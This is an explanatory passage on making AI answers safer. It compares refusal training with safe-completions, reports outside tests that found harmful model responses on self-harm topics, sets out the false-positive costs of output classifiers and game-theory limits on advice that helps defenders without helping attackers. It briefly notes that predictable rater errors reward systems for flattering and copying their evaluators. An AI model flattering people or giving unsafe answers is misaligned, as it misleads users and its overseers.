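The helpfulness score also counts how well an answer supports the user's "underlying well-being and goals". A model that withholds the requested facts can therefore still earn a reward by suggesting something else the user could do. Such a suggestion is advice, so the method for making a question-answerer safer also trains it to be an advisor.

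Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In a controlled pair, only the safety training differed. The other pair consisted of o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed from o3 in many other ways too. In one test, people compared answers to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
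|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

Automated graders found similar results on about 9,000 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on others, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity.

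The remaining failures were also milder. In a test on dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI was measuring its own method, but the controlled comparison between two models is good evidence that the training itself made the models more helpful without making them less safe overall.

### Later tests of safe-completions

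The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, soon got a less favourable result when it put 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, reports that GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 of the prompts and GPT-4o to 52, with particular problems on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The group blamed safe-completions, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

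The test compared whole products, so it can't show that the training method caused the difference. The gap of 11 answers in 120 could also be partly due to chance. Futurism reports that OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect its improvements in early October. OpenAI says an update on 3 October reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about distress by 65–80%.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, a more systematic test, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same and only the apparent purpose changes, from harmless to ambiguous to malicious. They scored 20 models on helpfulness, giving zero for any unsafe answer. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 out of 1, and the average across all models was 0.42. No model could score 1, because a malicious request leaves little room for safe help. The ranking also calls for some caution, because GPT-5.4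 generated the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6, another tested model, graded the answers.

Uppaal and colleagues' more important finding was that answers discussing a risky subject in general terms, without practical details, were often unsafe because they could still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. OpenAI's method allows such answers. Models did much better when they changed the task to a safer one and answered that concretely. For example, a model asked how burglars choose houses could explain how to protect a house.

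The models were most consistently safe when people asked for plans and procedures, and less so when they asked for explanations and troubleshooting. A rule that allowed explanations and banned advice would therefore miss much of the danger.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, which keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Filters that read the answer

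Developers can also put a separate program, called an output classifier, between the model and the user. It reads the answer and estimates the probability that it belongs to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the user doesn't get the answer. The Scientist AI's guardrail works similarly, except that the predictor checks its own answers.

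A separate classifier can block a dangerous answer even if the model's own training failed, but it will also block some harmless ones. Suppose a service gives a million answers, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 95% of the dangerous answers and 0.5% of the harmless ones will block 95 dangerous answers and about 5,000 harmless ones. About 98% of the answers it blocks are then harmless, even though it classifies nearly every answer correctly. A higher threshold for blocking would reduce these mistakes but let more dangerous answers through.

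Like the safe-completion score, a classifier usually evaluates one answer at a time, so it can miss harm that arises only when several answers are combined.

### When the same advice reaches attackers and defenders

Better filters can't remove every conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Someone who asks how a coworker might try to upset them could be the target or the culprit. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for advice that would help only a sincere person. It replied that no answer could work only for sincere people, then suggested steps such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. These steps help a target more than a culprit, but perhaps help the target less than a full answer would.

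To find out whether a perfect AI could avoid the conflict, Mattsson and colleagues model a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests. Both have limited computing power, and an oracle without such limits advises them. They prove that the following three properties can't all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness.** The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out his.
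- **No situational awareness.** The oracle can't tell the two apart, so both get the same advice.

A small game shows why. Each night, a guard can watch either a bank holding $3 million or a warehouse holding $1 million, and a thief can rob whichever site she isn't watching. She does best by choosing at random and watching the bank three nights in four. The thief then expects $750,000 from either site. Once he knows her schedule, he can solve a simple equation to find his best plan, which is to try the bank one night in four.

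Anyone could solve this game without help. In a very large game, finding the guard's schedule may be too hard for both players, but deriving the thief's plan from it is much easier. An oracle that publishes the schedule has therefore helped the thief too. (Computer scientists believe that finding the schedule really is the harder task, but they haven't proved it.)

In this model, a guard who follows the schedule loses at most $750,000 a night on average, whatever the thief knows. The danger is therefore greater for guards who never hear the advice or ignore it.

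Any two of the properties can hold together if the attacker can't find his best strategy without help. The oracle can give its answer to only the defender, to everyone, or to no one.

Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack information instead of computing power. Suppose two people search for a treasure in one of two places and split it if both find it. If only the defender learns where it is, she gets three quarters of it on average. If both learn, each gets half, as they would have without the oracle.

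An oracle can help a defender more by answering selectively than by revealing everything. In another game with four equally likely situations, knowing the facts helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. An oracle that reveals the facts only when they help the defender raises her average result from 1/2 to 3/4, while revealing them in all four situations leaves it at 1/2.

Even a well-meaning oracle can make things worse if the attacker knows about it. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender's result is 2. An oracle trying to help the defender will announce when she is strong, because this deters the attack and raises her result to 3. The attacker then interprets silence as weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. Her average result falls from 2 to −3.5.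 She would be better off if the oracle could commit in advance to saying nothing.

These results suggest which property to give up. Some developers already weaken the third property by initially restricting their most capable models to approved users. An oracle could also ask follow-up questions that sincere users would find easier to answer than attackers would, but attackers may be willing to imitate sincere users, and checking identities takes away some of users' privacy. Deliberately imperfect advice would also protect against attackers, though customers might prefer a competitor that gave its best advice.

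### Checks that still work on advice

Developers can grade a factual answer once they know the fact. But the quality of advice shows only after someone follows it, so people have to grade most advice on how good it seems. Their mistakes are predictable, since the people who talked to flattering chatbots consistently gave them higher ratings. According to Friedl and colleagues' theorem, predictable mistakes of this kind reward a system for copying its evaluators.

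The factual parts of advice are easier to check. If a system recommends drug B to our blood-pressure patient, her doctor can look up how much B lowers blood pressure and how often A causes a cough. Two systems could debate either number. A debate can't settle how much she should mind coughing, but she can test whether the advice depends on how much she does. If the system still recommends B after she says she hardly minds a cough, its recommendation is probably based on something other than her stated preferences.

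She can also write down her own choice before she asks, then compare the recommended drug with the alternative, as the first chess player did with his moves. She will then know when the system has changed her mind and can ask her doctor about the reason, though she won't know which choice is better. A filter can block a recommendation of a lethal dose, but it can't determine whether A or B suits her.

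When a decision is easy to reverse, a trial is the best check. The patient can take B for a month, measure her blood pressure and switch if it is still too high. A channel is hard to undo, so the town's engineers have to test the soil in the tannery yard before digging.
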